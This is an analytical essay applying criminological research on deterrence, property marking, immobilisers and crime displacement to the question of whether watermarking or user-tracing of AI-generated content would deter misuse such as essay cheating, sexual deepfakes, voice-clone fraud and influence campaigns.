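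Some misuse doesn't require copying the output out of the service. A fraudster may ask a chatbot for advice and then act on it from memory, and Grok posts its edited photographs in the same thread where users request them. The provider already has these requests in its logs and can trace them without marking the output. Any deterrence then comes from the account record, and making the output less portable adds none.

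Someone who fears the mark may also try to have it removed. He usually can't confirm that a hidden mark is gone, because the provider keeps the decoder, so he would be taking a risk. But deterrence depends on how safe he feels. In *Perceived Control, Severity, Certainty, and Emotional Fear*, a survey of 829 young adults, people who felt more in control of whether they got caught also thought getting caught was less certain. A removal tool that people trust could therefore weaken deterrence even if it doesn't work.

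It is harder to ensure that somebody checks and acts. Most people who see a fake will never test it, and those who want to may not have access to the decoder. If they find a per-user mark, the provider may refuse to name the customer without a court order. But victims have a strong reason to ask for a check, and the response doesn't have to be a prosecution. In October 1967, customers of the Bell Telephone System reported 52,334 abusive calls, and only 78 led to convictions, yet Clarke reports that a police warning was often enough to stop a persistent caller.

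Nagin points out that the certainty of punishment is a product of several probabilities, and this also applies to misusers of traceable outputs. Suppose that a mark survives in 90% of misused outputs, somebody checks 20% of those, 80% of the checks lead to the right person, and somebody acts in half of those cases. The chance that a misuser faces any consequence is then 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5, or about 7%. With these invented figures, more checking would help more than a more durable mark. A mark that always survived would raise the chance only to 8%, while twice as many checks would raise it to 14%. To reach the 30% that Tyler mentions, somebody would have to check 83% of the marked outputs.

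Even a successful check may lead to the wrong person, as when someone steals an account or reposts an innocent picture with a false caption. People with the most to hide are the most likely to use false accounts, so tracing will tend to catch careless people. It could still be worthwhile if most misusers are careless. Most of the cases that Marchal and colleagues examined took little technical skill, but registering under a false name takes little skill too, so unskilled misusers may still avoid being traced.

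Deterrence also depends on whether the misuser knows the output is traceable and cares. Hardly anyone reads terms of service, so a warning there would reach few people. A provider could instead show the warning next to the button that generates the image. Clarke similarly expects the slogan "Shoplifting is stealing" to affect a thief's decision much more in a shop than on a school noticeboard. Even a well-timed warning won't deter everyone. Tyler reports that deterrence works for crimes with an economic motive but not for expressive crimes or those committed in the heat of the moment. Apel finds that perceived risk may have less influence on people in emotionally or socially charged situations.

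A misuser who knows that outputs can be traced, and cares, can still choose a service that doesn't trace its users. This is most likely among people who know of an alternative and lose little by using it. Others may not bother to look, may distrust an unfamiliar site, or may get worse results there. How many people move depends on how hard it is to switch services or remove the trace, which varies by tool and by type of misuse.

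The four cases below apply these premises. The conclusions about the student, the pupil and the fraudster rest mostly on reasoning from the premises rather than on measured effects. OpenAI has documented several real operations of the fourth kind.

### A student's essay

Suppose a student asks a chatbot for an essay and hands it in as her own. The text has to leave the service, and it is probably long enough to carry a detectable mark. Teachers already read every essay, so a university with access to a detector could check them all, and the name on the essay would identify her. If the mark survives 90% of the time and the university acts on half of the positive results, she has a 45% chance of facing consequences, well above Tyler's threshold.

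A teacher checking an essay for AI use rarely needs output that is tied to a user's identity. The teacher already knows who submitted the essay and wants to know whether a machine wrote it, which an ordinary origin mark could help to establish. An account name would help only in unusual cases, such as when one person generated essays for a whole class. It could also mislead the teacher if the student had borrowed a flatmate's account.

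Deciding what counts as misuse is the harder problem. A university may allow students to have a chatbot edit or translate their own work, but the resulting text can test positive for Claude's watermark. If the university treated every positive result as cheating, it would punish some students who had followed its rules.

The student is close to Cornish and Clarke's mundane offender. She has a degree to lose, and she may tell herself that everybody does it or that the chatbot only tidied up her ideas. A clear rule about permitted help and a signed declaration submitted with the essay would make these excuses harder to believe. Both would apply whichever chatbot she used. But the mark gives her a reason to choose a chatbot that doesn't add one, and if she has heard about the mark, she may well know of such a chatbot. Tracing seems most likely to deter students who use the nearest tool without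 much thought.

### A sexual image of a classmate

A 15-year-old boy who makes a sexual fake of a girl in his class usually has something to lose. His parents and school would be appalled, and the police might get involved. If he believed the image would be traced to him, he might stop. He may also be unusually easy to identify without a watermark, because pupils often know who first sent a picture to the group.

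The weakest premise is that the picture can be linked to its maker at all. Marchal and colleagues note that making sexual images of children, or of adults without their consent, generally breaks providers' rules whatever the maker does with them. A service that enforces such rules should refuse the request, so its per-user marks would matter only if the refusal failed. The operator of a tool built to make these pictures has little reason to put customers' names in them. If a picture has no mark, the probability calculated earlier is zero, however diligently the school checks.

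The boy may also be showing off to friends or responding to a dare, and Apel finds that risk can lose its influence in such socially charged situations. He may think of the picture as a joke because the body in it isn't really hers. A school could remove that excuse by explaining beforehand what it will do about such images and how they affect the people in them, which could help even when he uses an unmarked tool. Cornish and Clarke's framework also includes neutralising peer pressure, and the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing gives the example of separating troublemakers at school.

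Per-user marks are more promising in a general-purpose image app that the boy already uses under his own name. If the app's filter sometimes failed, a notice beside the upload button saying that images can be traced to his account might make him hesitate. A limit on downloads would deter him less, because he could still show friends the picture on his phone.

### A cloned voice

A fraudster copies a young man's voice, calls his grandmother and says that he needs bail money. The fraudster wants to make money, so in principle he should respond to the risk of being caught. But he opened the voice-cloning account under a false name with a throwaway email address, and even a perfect mark would lead only to that account. If 2% of traces got past the false name to his real identity, the 7% in the earlier example would fall below 0.2%. Checking every marked recording would raise the figure only to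 0.9%.

Checks are also unlikely. Marchal and colleagues distinguish impersonating someone in real time from making a static likeness of them. A static likeness, such as a fake photograph, leaves a file that people can inspect later, but a phone call may leave nothing. The grandmother hears the voice once, in a panic, and has no recording for anyone to check. A hidden mark might help her bank or phone company if they could detect it during the call, but they would need to know only that the voice was synthetic, not who made it.

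Before producing a recording, voice-cloning services can verify the customer's identity and confirm that the person whose voice is being cloned has agreed. The identity check makes later tracing more useful, provided the fraudster can't pass it with a stolen card or document. The consent check makes cloning harder, even for a customer who gives a false name.

How well a consent check prevents misuse depends on its design. A fraudster can easily tick a box that says "I have permission", although the box may stop an ordinary user who had never thought about consent. Asking the speaker to record a sentence that the service has just chosen is harder to get around, because an old voicemail won't contain that sentence. This check can still fail if the fraudster has another tool that imitates the voice well enough. Refusing to clone celebrities, as ElevenLabs does, doesn't protect people who aren't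 well known, such as a fraud victim's grandson.

ElevenLabs responded to the fake Biden call by banning an account. A ban hurts a customer who has built a business on the service, but a fraudster with a disposable account only has to open another. Requiring a credit card makes that harder, but honest customers then have to hand over their card details too. How well a per-user mark deters fraudsters therefore depends mostly on how strict the sign-up checks are.

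### A state-backed influence campaign

In October 2026, OpenAI banned accounts behind a Russian operation in Latin America and an Iranian operation that invented journalists, both described in its *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. OpenAI doesn't allow access from Russia, so the Russian operators used VPNs, which disguise a user's location. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), they mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them using it to create campaign content. Any tracing marks on those reports would have reached only that superior.

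The campaign operated publicly as the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a research platform. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that much of the Center's published material appeared to be original work by employees in Latin America, who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians. Anyone tracing the website would probably have found these employees first. Bot Mutiny adds that the operators seem to have controlled the Center through a fake persona named Mia Clark.

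Even correctly identifying the operators might not deter them. Their superiors want them to do this work, and a foreign prosecutor would struggle to reach them. Their employer could also replace anyone whose name became public, much as new dealers replace imprisoned ones in Tyler's account of why imprisonment has a limited effect on crime. The employer might, however, fear wasting months of work on a front that investigators expose.

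An origin mark could help with that without naming anyone. The Russian operators also used ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents, and a journalist who found an AI mark on a supposedly official document would have a good reason not to publish it. The Iranian operation used seven fake Western journalists and placed nearly 100 articles, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). An editor who found a text mark in an article might question its author. But many real journalists also use AI, so a mark would be weaker evidence against an article than against a supposedly leaked document.

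AI-generated posts can also help investigators even when the risk of being traced is unlikely to deter the people behind them. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how an investigation of such posts on social media led the company to a much larger operation. The operation promoted a supposed expert community in Israel, with a website full of copied academic work and a "sovereignty" index that flattered Russia. It seems to have reached few people. OpenAI had been publishing reports on covert campaigns for more than two years by then, so exposure hasn't stopped all of them. But any groups that gave up because of it would not appear in the reports.

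### What Reddit users thought of a ban

Researchers have occasionally applied situational crime prevention to deepfakes (realistic AI fakes of people), but their data provide little evidence about deterrence. *Deepfake Detection in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* considers measures that raise effort and risk. It evaluates them by running generated images and videos through existing tools, which can show whether a detector works but not whether anyone refrains from making a fake.

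In *Dealing with deepfakes*, Kikerpill, Siibak and Valli (2021) analysed 582 comments that users posted under Reddit's announcement that it was banning pornographic deepfakes. They used a version of the 25 techniques that they had adapted for online platforms. Users complained that Reddit enforced its rules inconsistently and without transparency, and that the change was sudden and poorly explained. The researchers concluded that enforcement seemed to depend more on outside influences, such as media attention and money, than on a settled wish to reduce harm.

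These complaints matter because a rule that looks arbitrary gives people an excuse to break it. Tyler reports that compliance depends more on whether people believe an authority has the right to make rules than on deterrence, and that this belief depends largely on fair procedures. His evidence comes mostly from police and courts, but a provider that introduces tracing without explaining it could similarly lose users' cooperation. Users who distrust the provider may be less willing to report abuse, and some who have done nothing wrong may leave.

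The comments can't show what anyone did next. People who comment on a rule change are not a random sample of users, and many may never have made a deepfake. Someone who planned to continue elsewhere had little reason to announce it. *Studying the Online Deepfake Community*, by Timmerman, Mehta and colleagues, reports that eight days after Reddit removed its main deepfake forum, a privately owned site called MrDeepFakes opened to take over as the community's hub.

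## What marking and disabling goods did to theft

Few researchers have measured what happens when a provider makes a file harder to reuse. The evidence on ordinary goods is much better, because police and manufacturers have spent decades trying to make them less useful to thieves. Some schemes marked goods with the owner's details, which is the closest physical parallel to an identity-bound output. Others stopped goods from working for anyone but the owner. Disabling goods has a better record against theft than marking them, but few restrictions on AI-generated content disable the content.

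Thieves concentrate on relatively few products. Clarke (1999) found that these tend to be concealable, removable, available, valuable, enjoyable and disposable (CRAVED), where "disposable" means easy to resell. Clarke suggested that how often thieves take a product may depend critically on this attribute alone.

"Removable" and "disposable" correspond closely to two parts of portability. A file is removable if a user can take it out of the service, and disposable if someone else will accept it, such as a buyer or an audience that believes a fake. An image file is far more removable than a television because copying it takes almost no effort. A limit on downloads can make the file less removable. A watermark leaves it just as removable but can make it less disposable, by giving the next person a reason to refuse it. If Clarke is right, watermarks affect the attribute that matters most, but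 they work only if the next person looks for the mark and objects to it.

### Marks on household goods

In the 1970s several American cities ran Operation Identification schemes, in which residents marked their valuables and put up a sign saying so. According to Knutsson, who evaluated a Swedish version, organisers of such schemes hoped the sign would deter burglars and the marks would make receivers of stolen goods unwilling to take them.

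*Property Marking* (Laycock, 1985) summarises Heller and colleagues' national study of the American schemes. After joining, participants suffered 33% fewer burglaries in Seattle and 25% fewer in St. Louis, but burglary did not fall citywide. The marks did not noticeably hamper the sale of stolen goods, and Heller found no evidence that they led to more arrests or convictions.

Laycock attributes the flat city-wide figures to burglars still having plenty of unprotected homes to choose from. Low participation could also explain them without any displacement. If 10% of homes joined and their burglaries fell by a third, the city's total would drop by only about 3%, which is easy to miss among ordinary yearly changes. In the Swedish scheme, participation near Stockholm rose from about 13% to just under 30% over four years, but Knutsson concluded that burglary had not fallen even for those who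 joined.

Laycock then studied a scheme designed to give marking its best chance. In November 1983, police and volunteers called at homes throughout three villages in a South Wales valley. The visits followed a letter from the Chief Constable, and the scheme received television coverage. The callers handed out free pens, some with ultraviolet ink, for residents to write their postcode and house number on their goods. They also gave out stickers for doors and windows. Of the 2,234 homes, 72% displayed a sticker.

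Over the following year, reported burglaries in the valley fell from 128 to 74. Homes with a sticker accounted for the whole fall, dropping from 91 burglaries to 35, while homes without one went from 37 to 39. Both groups had started at about six burglaries per 100 homes. Burglars did not seem to have switched to homes without stickers, though Laycock had chosen a valley enclosed by hills partly because burglars there had few other places to go. The study had no comparison area, and residents decided for themselves whether to join.

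The types of burglary give some indication of whether the marks or the publicity reduced burglary. Many homes had prepaid gas or electricity meters that held coins, which nobody could mark. The table adds up Laycock's figures for the three villages, counting a burglary twice if the thief took both goods and meter cash.

| Type of burglary | Homes with a sticker, year before and year after | Other homes, year before and year after |
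|---|---|---|
| Goods that residents could mark | 31, then 11 | 15, then 16 |
| Cash from a fuel meter | 32, then 10 | 8, then 16 |
| Other | 26, then 13 | 20, then 13 |

Well over half of the fall came from thefts of meter cash and other burglaries that didn't involve markable goods, which suggests that the marks weren't the only cause. Laycock cites an estimate that up to 80% of reported meter break-ins were householders robbing their own meters, and suspects that some of them stopped because they could hardly claim a burglary after joining a police scheme. Excluding meter break-ins, burglaries of homes with a sticker still fell from 57 to 24. Meter break-ins doubled at other homes, which might be displacement, but the numbers are so small that it could easily be chance.

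Results also differed between the villages. In the two with little burglary, losses of markable goods from participating homes fell from ten to none and other losses hardly changed, as expected if the marks mattered. On the council estate, where burglary was common, every type of loss fell. Laycock concluded that any "burglar beware" label would have worked as well there, provided burglars believed it. The police had almost certainly visited some of the burglars.

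The marks had little chance to work in any other way. Residents reported that only two televisions and two hi-fi units among the stolen goods were marked, and the scheme did not lead to the recovery of any stolen property. Laycock's 1991 follow-up, *Operation identification, or the power of publicity*, found a still larger fall in the second year, according to the Inter-American Development Bank's *Property Marking*.

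A more recent scheme in Shropshire gave residents free marking packs and stickers. The University of Warwick's *Public confidence and crime reduction* estimates that areas where residents received them had 29% fewer burglaries than expected between 2015 and 2017, with a likely range of 15% to 41%. Residents received the packs and stickers together, so this comparison can't separate their effects either.

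The Welsh result suggests that a provider of generated content could deter some people with a prominent notice, even if hardly anyone checked the mark.

### Marked parts and immobilised engines

American car manufacturers tried both marking and disabling under the same law. From 1984 Congress required them to put identifying numbers on 14 parts of the most stolen models, to deter professionals who broke up cars for parts. *The great American car crime decline* (Farrell, 2025) reviews the evaluations. A government report found that thefts of marked cars were up to 20% below the expected level when the cars were new, but the difference seemed to have disappeared by the time they were two years old. The report suggested that professionals had learned to erase the numbers.

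A later evaluation found little effect. Joyriders had no reason to care about the numbers, and the marks couldn't help with cars that thieves exported. Police officers and repair shops mostly knew little about the marks, so they often didn't know to check even the numbers that survived.

The law exempted models from marking if they had an anti-theft device that was likely to work as well. From 1986, General Motors introduced an electronic immobiliser, which prevents the engine from starting without the right key, on the models that thieves favoured. Farrell compared these with similar models without the device. Average annual thefts per 1,000 new cars fell from 9.5 in 1983–88 to 2.1 in 1992–95 for the protected models, and from 4.5 to 4.3 for the others. The protected models went from about twice the theft rate of the others to about half of it, which would be hard to explain by a change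 in which models thieves preferred.

Farrell also argues that immobilisers caused the entire 80% fall in American vehicle theft between 1990 and 2020, but this is more doubtful. Van Ours and Vollaard (2013), in *The Engine Immobilizer*, estimate that only about a third of cars on American roads had an immobiliser 20 years after the device was introduced. Farrell replies that manufacturers protected the riskiest models first, so a minority of cars could account for much of the theft. But many other crimes fell over the same decades, and a common cause is hard to rule out.

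### Protecting every car or only the new ones

West Germany and Britain introduced the steering column lock in different ways. West Germany required it on new cars and motorcycles from July 1961 and, by the end of June 1962, on those already in use. In Britain, manufacturers fitted it only to new cars, under a voluntary agreement, starting in 1970.

Vehicle thefts in West Germany were 20% lower in 1963 than in 1960, according to *Steering Column Locks and Motor Vehicle Theft* (Webb, 1994). Researchers had previously put the fall in car theft at 63%, but Webb explains that the police statistics behind it included motorcycles before 1963 and left them out afterwards. The immediate effect of the locks on car theft alone is therefore unknown. The theft rate for cars and other vehicles with at least four wheels kept falling into the 1980s.

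Motorcycles and mopeds became the main target instead, making up 70% of stolen vehicles by 1980. Small mopeds were exempt from the rule, and thieves can wheel or carry a light moped away even if it has a lock. When a helmet law later reduced these thefts, theft did not shift back to cars.

In Britain, new cars fell from 20.9% of the stolen vehicles in a study sample in 1969 to 5.1% in 1973. But the risk to older cars nearly doubled, and vehicle thefts nationwide rose by 42%. Only 37% of London's cars had steering locks by then, so a thief could usually find a car without one nearby. *Reducing criminal opportunity*, a later British government report, concluded that the locks had "checked rather than halted" the rise in car crime.

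Besides coverage, lock quality may also have contributed to the difference. West Germany tested locks at a central facility. Britain had no such facility, and London's traffic police found they could overcome many locks when they needed to move illegally parked cars.

The best estimate of how much theft moves to unprotected cars comes from the Netherlands. In 1995 the EU decided to require immobilisers in all new cars from October 1998, and manufacturers made them standard at different times between those dates. This let Van Ours and Vollaard compare cars of the same model built before and after the change. They followed 24 models until 2008, controlling for calendar year, year of manufacture and the car's age, which affects its risk of theft for reasons unrelated to immobilisers. To measure displacement, they checked whether thefts of unprotected cars rose once protected ones were on sale.

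*The engine immobiliser* (van Ours and Vollaard, 2016), the published version of the study, estimates the net reduction in car theft at 40%. Farrell reports that the reduction was 60% before subtracting displacement, so thefts that shifted to unprotected cars cancelled about a third of the benefit. The working paper had estimated a 26% rise in thefts of those cars, but with a wide margin of error. Preventing one theft meant fitting 34 cars with a €50 device, and the total of €1,700 is well below the €5,000 to €12,000 that a car theft costs society, according to the working paper.

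Displacement should also have shrunk as owners scrapped their older cars. Almost 90% of Dutch cars had an immobiliser 20 years after the device came on the market. Farrell argues that the study overstates long-term displacement because it covered the early years, when easy targets were still common.

The immobiliser protected cheap cars about twice as well as more expensive ones. For the most expensive class, the estimated effect was too small to distinguish from zero. Van Ours and Vollaard think the device was better at stopping people who wanted a ride home after a night out than professionals who stole cars to sell. If misuse of generated content followed a similar pattern, restrictions would stop many pranks and impulsive fakes but few organised frauds.

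### Phones that stop working

A kill switch lets the owner of a stolen phone disable it remotely. Apple added one, called Activation Lock, to iPhones in September 2013. Over the next 12 months, iPhone thefts fell by 40% in San Francisco and 25% in New York, and smartphone thefts in London halved. These figures, in Fortune's *Those kill switches on smartphones are working* (2015), came from officials, several of whom were campaigning for laws requiring kill switches.

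Some thieves apparently changed targets. WBUR's *iPhone Kill Switch Reducing Theft* (2014) reports that thefts of Samsung products increased while robberies of Apple products fell. New York's attorney general thought criminals had learned to pick phones without the switch. If so, the switch deterred iPhone theft, but the fall in iPhone thefts overstates how many thefts it prevented overall. London's figure doesn't have this problem because it covers all smartphones, though a wider fall in street crime could have contributed to it.

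Other evidence is mixed. A national survey by Consumer Reports (2015) also found fewer phone thefts, but the magazine had changed its method since the previous survey, which may explain part of the drop. Commsrisk describes a Wall Street Journal review that found theft had fallen in some cities after the switch arrived but not in others. The phones were the same everywhere, so the switch alone can't easily explain the difference. Thieves in some cities may have known less about the switch, or had buyers who could reactivate phones.

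Timing also makes Activation Lock's effect harder to isolate. The lock became a default only with the iPhone 6 in 2014, according to PYMNTS's *Kill Switches Do More Than Protect Data*, so owners still had to turn it on during most of the early fall in thefts. Thieves couldn't tell from the outside who had done so, which may have protected everyone with an iPhone. Passcodes may also explain some of the fall. Civil Service Quarterly's *Stop thief how data can help prevent mobile phone theft* (2014), which analyses London police data, notes that the update that introduced the lock also made people opt out of a passcode instead of opting in.

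*Tackling device theft* (2025), a report from the mobile industry's trade body, GSMA, describes phone theft as more sophisticated than it was ten years earlier, partly because anti-theft measures had succeeded.

### What successful measures had in common

Protecting most goods by default left thieves with fewer unprotected targets. Drivers in West Germany got steering locks and Dutch buyers got immobilisers without having to ask for them, whereas police in the American marking schemes had to recruit households one at a time. If only one AI provider marks its images, it is in much the same position as a British manufacturer in 1970. It can reduce misuse of its own product while misuse of its competitors' products rises.

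The measure also had to be hard to defeat on each item. Numbers on car parts seem to have lost their effect within two years. European immobilisers worked for about ten years before thieves found an electronic way around them, and even that method took preparation and technical knowledge.

The main weakness of marks was that they only worked if someone looked for them and cared. Few buyers of a cheap television would shine an ultraviolet lamp on it. Buyers don't have to check a disabled phone for a mark, because they can see that it doesn't work. Among the restrictions on generated content, a visible watermark is the closest to a disabled phone, because people can see it without checking for it.

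Finally, offenders had to know about the measure before they acted. Laycock thought it was probably as important to tell burglars about a marking scheme as to tell the public. But such knowledge can also direct thieves to easier targets. Dutch number plates show roughly when a car was made, and the Peugeot 205 never had an immobiliser as standard, so an informed thief could recognise at a glance a car likely to lack one. A notice on an image generator saying that its images can be traced could similarly direct people who want to misuse it to generators without tracing.

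### How files differ from cars

A thief has to defeat the immobiliser on every car he steals. Few car thieves used bypass devices, even years after they became available. Russell Webster summarises a report whose authors could not explain this, but suggested that the price and the need to plan ahead might put off opportunists. Files differ from cars because one person can write a program that removes the protection, and everyone else can copy it. Not everyone needs the program, since thousands of people can share a single unprotected copy of a picture.

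The difference is one of degree, because a weakness in a car's design can also spread. Automotive IQ's *The Changing Face of Car Theft* says that when many manufacturers use similar security, criminals can exploit one weakness across most of the market. In the 2020s a flaw in Hyundai and Kia cars led to a surge in thefts, and the manufacturers responded with a software update. An AI provider can also improve its watermark for future outputs, but it can't update files that have already left the service.

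An immobiliser's success against car thieves is also weak evidence of how well a restriction on AI-generated images would work, because the people it is meant to stop have more access and more time. A car thief doesn't have the key and usually has to work quickly in a public place. Someone who requests an image receives it legitimately and can work on it at home for as long as he likes, much like a driver who wants to disable the speed limiter on his own car.

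On the other hand, the recipient of a fake may be more likely to check it than the buyer of a stolen television. The buyer gets a bargain and has little reason to look for a postcode marked on it. A newspaper that prints a fake photograph, or a bank that accepts a cloned voice, stands to lose from the mistake and so has a reason to check. That reason disappears when the audience doesn't mind that something is fake, as with many sexual images.

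The most important difference may be how long unprotected alternatives remain available. Displacement in the Netherlands could fade because old cars wore out, and Australia sped up the process by retrofitting immobilisers to cars already on the road. An open-weight model doesn't wear out, and its developer can't retrofit a watermark to copies people have already downloaded. Each of those copies can produce any number of unmarked images. The model may fall behind newer ones in quality, which gives some users a reason to switch, but someone who only needs a passable fake can keep using it indefinitely.

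## How often prevented crime moves elsewhere

When immobilisers prevented car thefts in the Netherlands, thieves made up for about a third of them by stealing unprotected cars instead. That share may be higher or lower for other crimes. Criminologists have looked for displacement in more than a hundred evaluations of locks, cameras, lighting and police patrols, and most reviewers have found it less common than people assume. But criminologists have mostly looked for crime moving to nearby streets, which is probably the kind of displacement that matters least for generated content.

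### Six ways for misuse to move

Suppose a fraudster uses an image service to make fake advertisements in which a famous television presenter recommends an investment. The service then starts tying every image to the account that requested it. Criminologists distinguish six forms of displacement, and any of them could occur here.

| What changes | What might happen next |
|---|---|
| Place | The fraudster makes the same advertisements with another company's service |
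| Time | He makes a large stock of images before the new rule takes effect |
| Target | He aims the advertisements at a country whose police are unlikely to trace him |
| Method | He pastes the presenter's face into real photographs with ordinary editing software |
| Offence | He gives up advertisements and sends phishing emails |
| Offender | He stops, and another fraudster cheats the people he would have cheated |

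Displacement can be hard to spot. The European Crime Prevention Network's briefing *Does crime prevented mean crime displaced?* gives the example of pickpockets who stop robbing inattentive people discreetly and start staging distractions. The total number of thefts might stay the same, but anyone counting only thefts by the old method would see a drop. Offender displacement is especially easy to miss because the original offender has stopped and someone else has taken over.

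Displacement can still leave the public better off, as it would if the fraudster's emails fooled fewer people than his advertisements did. Criminologists call this benign displacement. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing calls displacement malign when it makes matters worse, for instance because the new crime is more serious or falls on more vulnerable people. A rule that protected only celebrities could cause malign displacement if people who make sexual fakes targeted classmates and colleagues instead.

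### Why crime can also fall where nobody acted

In 1994, Clarke and Weisburd's *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits* proposed the term "diffusion of benefits" for an effect that researchers had given several vague names, such as "halo effect" and "free bonus". The term covers benefits to places, people, crimes and times that a measure didn't target. The paper offers two explanations for the effect.

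A measure can also reduce crime in places it doesn't cover, partly because offenders overestimate its reach. A bus company in the north of England ran 80 double-deckers and put working cameras on two of them and dummy cameras on three. Vandalism fell sharply across the whole fleet. The company had taken one of the camera buses round local schools, and the cameras had led to some well-publicised arrests, so children knew that a camera could identify them but not which buses had one. When the University of Surrey installed cameras in its car parks, thefts and vandalism fell from 138 incidents to 65 in a year, and they fell just as much in the one car park that the cameras didn't cover, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing.

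The other explanation is discouragement. Offenders may conclude that a type of crime is no longer worth the trouble, even if they don't fear arrest. On one British housing estate, the authorities replaced coin-fed fuel meters with ordinary billed ones, but only in homes that had already been burgled. Burglary fell throughout the estate. Burglars could no longer count on finding a box of coins in any given home, so every home became less attractive. In another study, drivers stopped putting fake coins in old parking meters after new meters nearby had rejected the coins. The drivers could probably tell the two kinds of meter apart, but had given up carrying the fakes.

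Users may overestimate how many AI services trace them. Someone who has seen several fake news pictures exposed within an hour may also decide that such hoaxes no longer work, and not look for a generator that doesn't mark its output.

However, people are harder to keep uncertain when they can share information. A user can often find out by searching which image services add a mark, whereas a vandal can't easily find out which buses have cameras. Clarke and Weisburd note that owners of cars with hidden tracking devices like to advertise them with a sticker, which protects their own car but helps thieves find cars without the device. For Caller-ID, they suggested giving displays to a random selection of customers, so that callers would never know who had one. EUCPN likewise suggests publicising new cameras without listing every location. A provider could announce that it traces some outputs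 without saying which, although researchers would probably try to find out.

Diffusion can also distort an evaluation. After cameras were installed in some London Underground stations, thefts and robberies fell both there and in nearby stations without cameras. Researchers at the time treated the fall in the nearby stations as a coincidence. If it was diffusion, comparing the two groups of stations would understate the cameras' effect.

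### What 102 evaluations found

Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed more than 200 evaluations of situational crime prevention and found 102 with some information about side effects. Many of these covered several areas or crimes, so they yielded 574 observations. Displacement appeared in 26% of the observations and diffusion, in which the benefits spread beyond the intended targets, in 27%.

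The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* breaks down 572 of them by form, with no figures for offender displacement.

| Form | Observations | Showing displacement | Showing diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 62 (23%) | 100 (37%) |
| Offence | 140 | 36 (26%) | 22 (16%) |
| Target | 80 | 26 (33%) | 19 (24%) |
| Method | 49 | 11 (22%) | 6 (12%) |
| Time | 31 | 11 (36%) | 5 (16%) |

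The even balance between displacement and diffusion comes entirely from the first row. In the other 300 observations, displacement appeared 84 times and diffusion only 52. Perhaps evaluators looked for a change of method or timing mainly when they already suspected one, which would inflate those percentages. But making fakes at home doesn't depend on a particular location, so the other rows are more relevant here, though less reassuring. Only 49 observations concerned changes of method, the category that includes removing a mark.

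The percentages also don't measure how much crime moved. An evaluation counts as a case of displacement whether thieves replaced one in twenty of the prevented thefts or all of them. A small study that found no displacement could easily have missed it. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *About the Data Presented in Table 1* explains that two reviewers recorded whether each observation was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion. Many of the underlying studies were too weak to establish either, and a few reported displacement or diffusion without giving any data.

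New identification procedures in Sweden greatly reduced cheque fraud, and researchers found no sign that the fraudsters had turned to a range of other likely crimes. This is encouraging for measures that tie an act to a person. But identity checks can catch nearly every attempt at cheque fraud because a cheque is worthless until a bank accepts it, whereas a fake picture can do harm without passing through any particular institution.

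### Measuring how much of the gain is lost

Guerette and Bowers had enough data to compare displacement with the benefit in only 13 of the 102 evaluations. On average, when crime moved to neighbouring areas, the increase there was smaller than the reduction in the target area. They measured this with the weighted displacement quotient from Bowers and Johnson's (2003) *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects of Crime Prevention Activity*.

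The quotient needs crime counts from three areas. R is the number of crimes in the target area, D the number in a neighbouring area where displaced crime would probably go, and C the number in a control area that the measure shouldn't affect. The letters b and a stand for before and after. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Formulas for the WDQ and TNE to Measure Displacement and Diffusion* gives the formula as:

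WDQ = (Da/Ca − Db/Cb) ÷ (Ra/Ca − Rb/Cb)

Suppose crimes in the target area fall from 1,000 to 600, those in the neighbouring area rise from 500 to 600, and the control area stays at 2,000. The top of the fraction is 600/2,000 − 500/2,000, or 0.30 − 0.25 = 0.05. The bottom is 600/2,000 − 1,000/2,000, or 0.30 − 0.50 = −0.20. Dividing the top by the bottom gives −0.25, so displacement offset a quarter of the gain. The target area had 400 fewer crimes and its neighbour had 100 more, for a net reduction of 300.

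A positive quotient indicates diffusion. A quotient between 0 and −1 means that displacement cancelled part of the gain, and one below −1 means that it cancelled more than all of it. Bowers and Johnson insist that the quotient can be read this way only if crime fell in the target area relative to the control, because a measure that prevented no crime can't have displaced any.

The trend in the control area can change the result even when the crime counts in the target area and its neighbour stay the same. Suppose crimes in the control area had fallen from 2,000 to 1,600, as they might if crime was declining across the whole city. The expected number of crimes without the measure would then be 800 in the target area and 400 in its neighbour. The measure prevented 200 crimes in the target area, but the neighbour had 200 more than expected, so the quotient is −1 and the net benefit is zero.

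The quotient also doesn't include a measure of its uncertainty. If crimes fell from 10 to 6 in the target area, rose from 5 to 6 in the neighbouring area, and stayed at 20 in the control area, the result would again be −0.25, even though the one extra crime in the neighbouring area could easily be due to chance.

An AI provider couldn't calculate the quotient for a new watermark from its own records, which don't cover competitors' services or downloaded models.

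Even an evaluator with full access could miss displaced misuse if it was widely scattered. In the example, the neighbouring area's 100 extra crimes were a 20% increase, which an evaluator would notice. Spread evenly over 20 services with 500 incidents each, they would be a 1% rise at each service, well within ordinary variation. The criminologist Ken Pease, whom Clarke and Weisburd quote, similarly argues that evaluators could miss even total displacement if burglars scatter widely enough into robbery, cheque fraud and drug dealing.

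### Larger and better-controlled studies

Most evaluators have looked for displacement as an afterthought. *Does Crime Just Move Around the Corner?* (Weisburd, Wyckoff and colleagues, 2006) describes a study in Jersey City designed specifically to find it. Police cracked down on one area known for prostitution and another for drug dealing, and left the surrounding blocks alone. Researchers made more than 6,000 20-minute observations in and around the target areas. Activity on the surrounding blocks fell too. The researchers also interviewed offenders, some of whom said they wouldn't move because other offenders controlled the alternative areas.

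*Spatial displacement and diffusion of benefits among geographically focused policing initiatives* (Bowers, Johnson and colleagues, 2011) identified 44 studies of police operations in small areas and combined the results of 16. Compared with the trend in control areas, crime fell by 13% to 28% where the police had acted and by 4% to 12% in nearby areas. These are ranges because several studies reported more than one result, so the reviewers calculated one average with the most favourable results and another with the least favourable. The 4% fall was too uncertain to distinguish from no change. In the five randomised trials, crime in nearby areas fell by about 13%.

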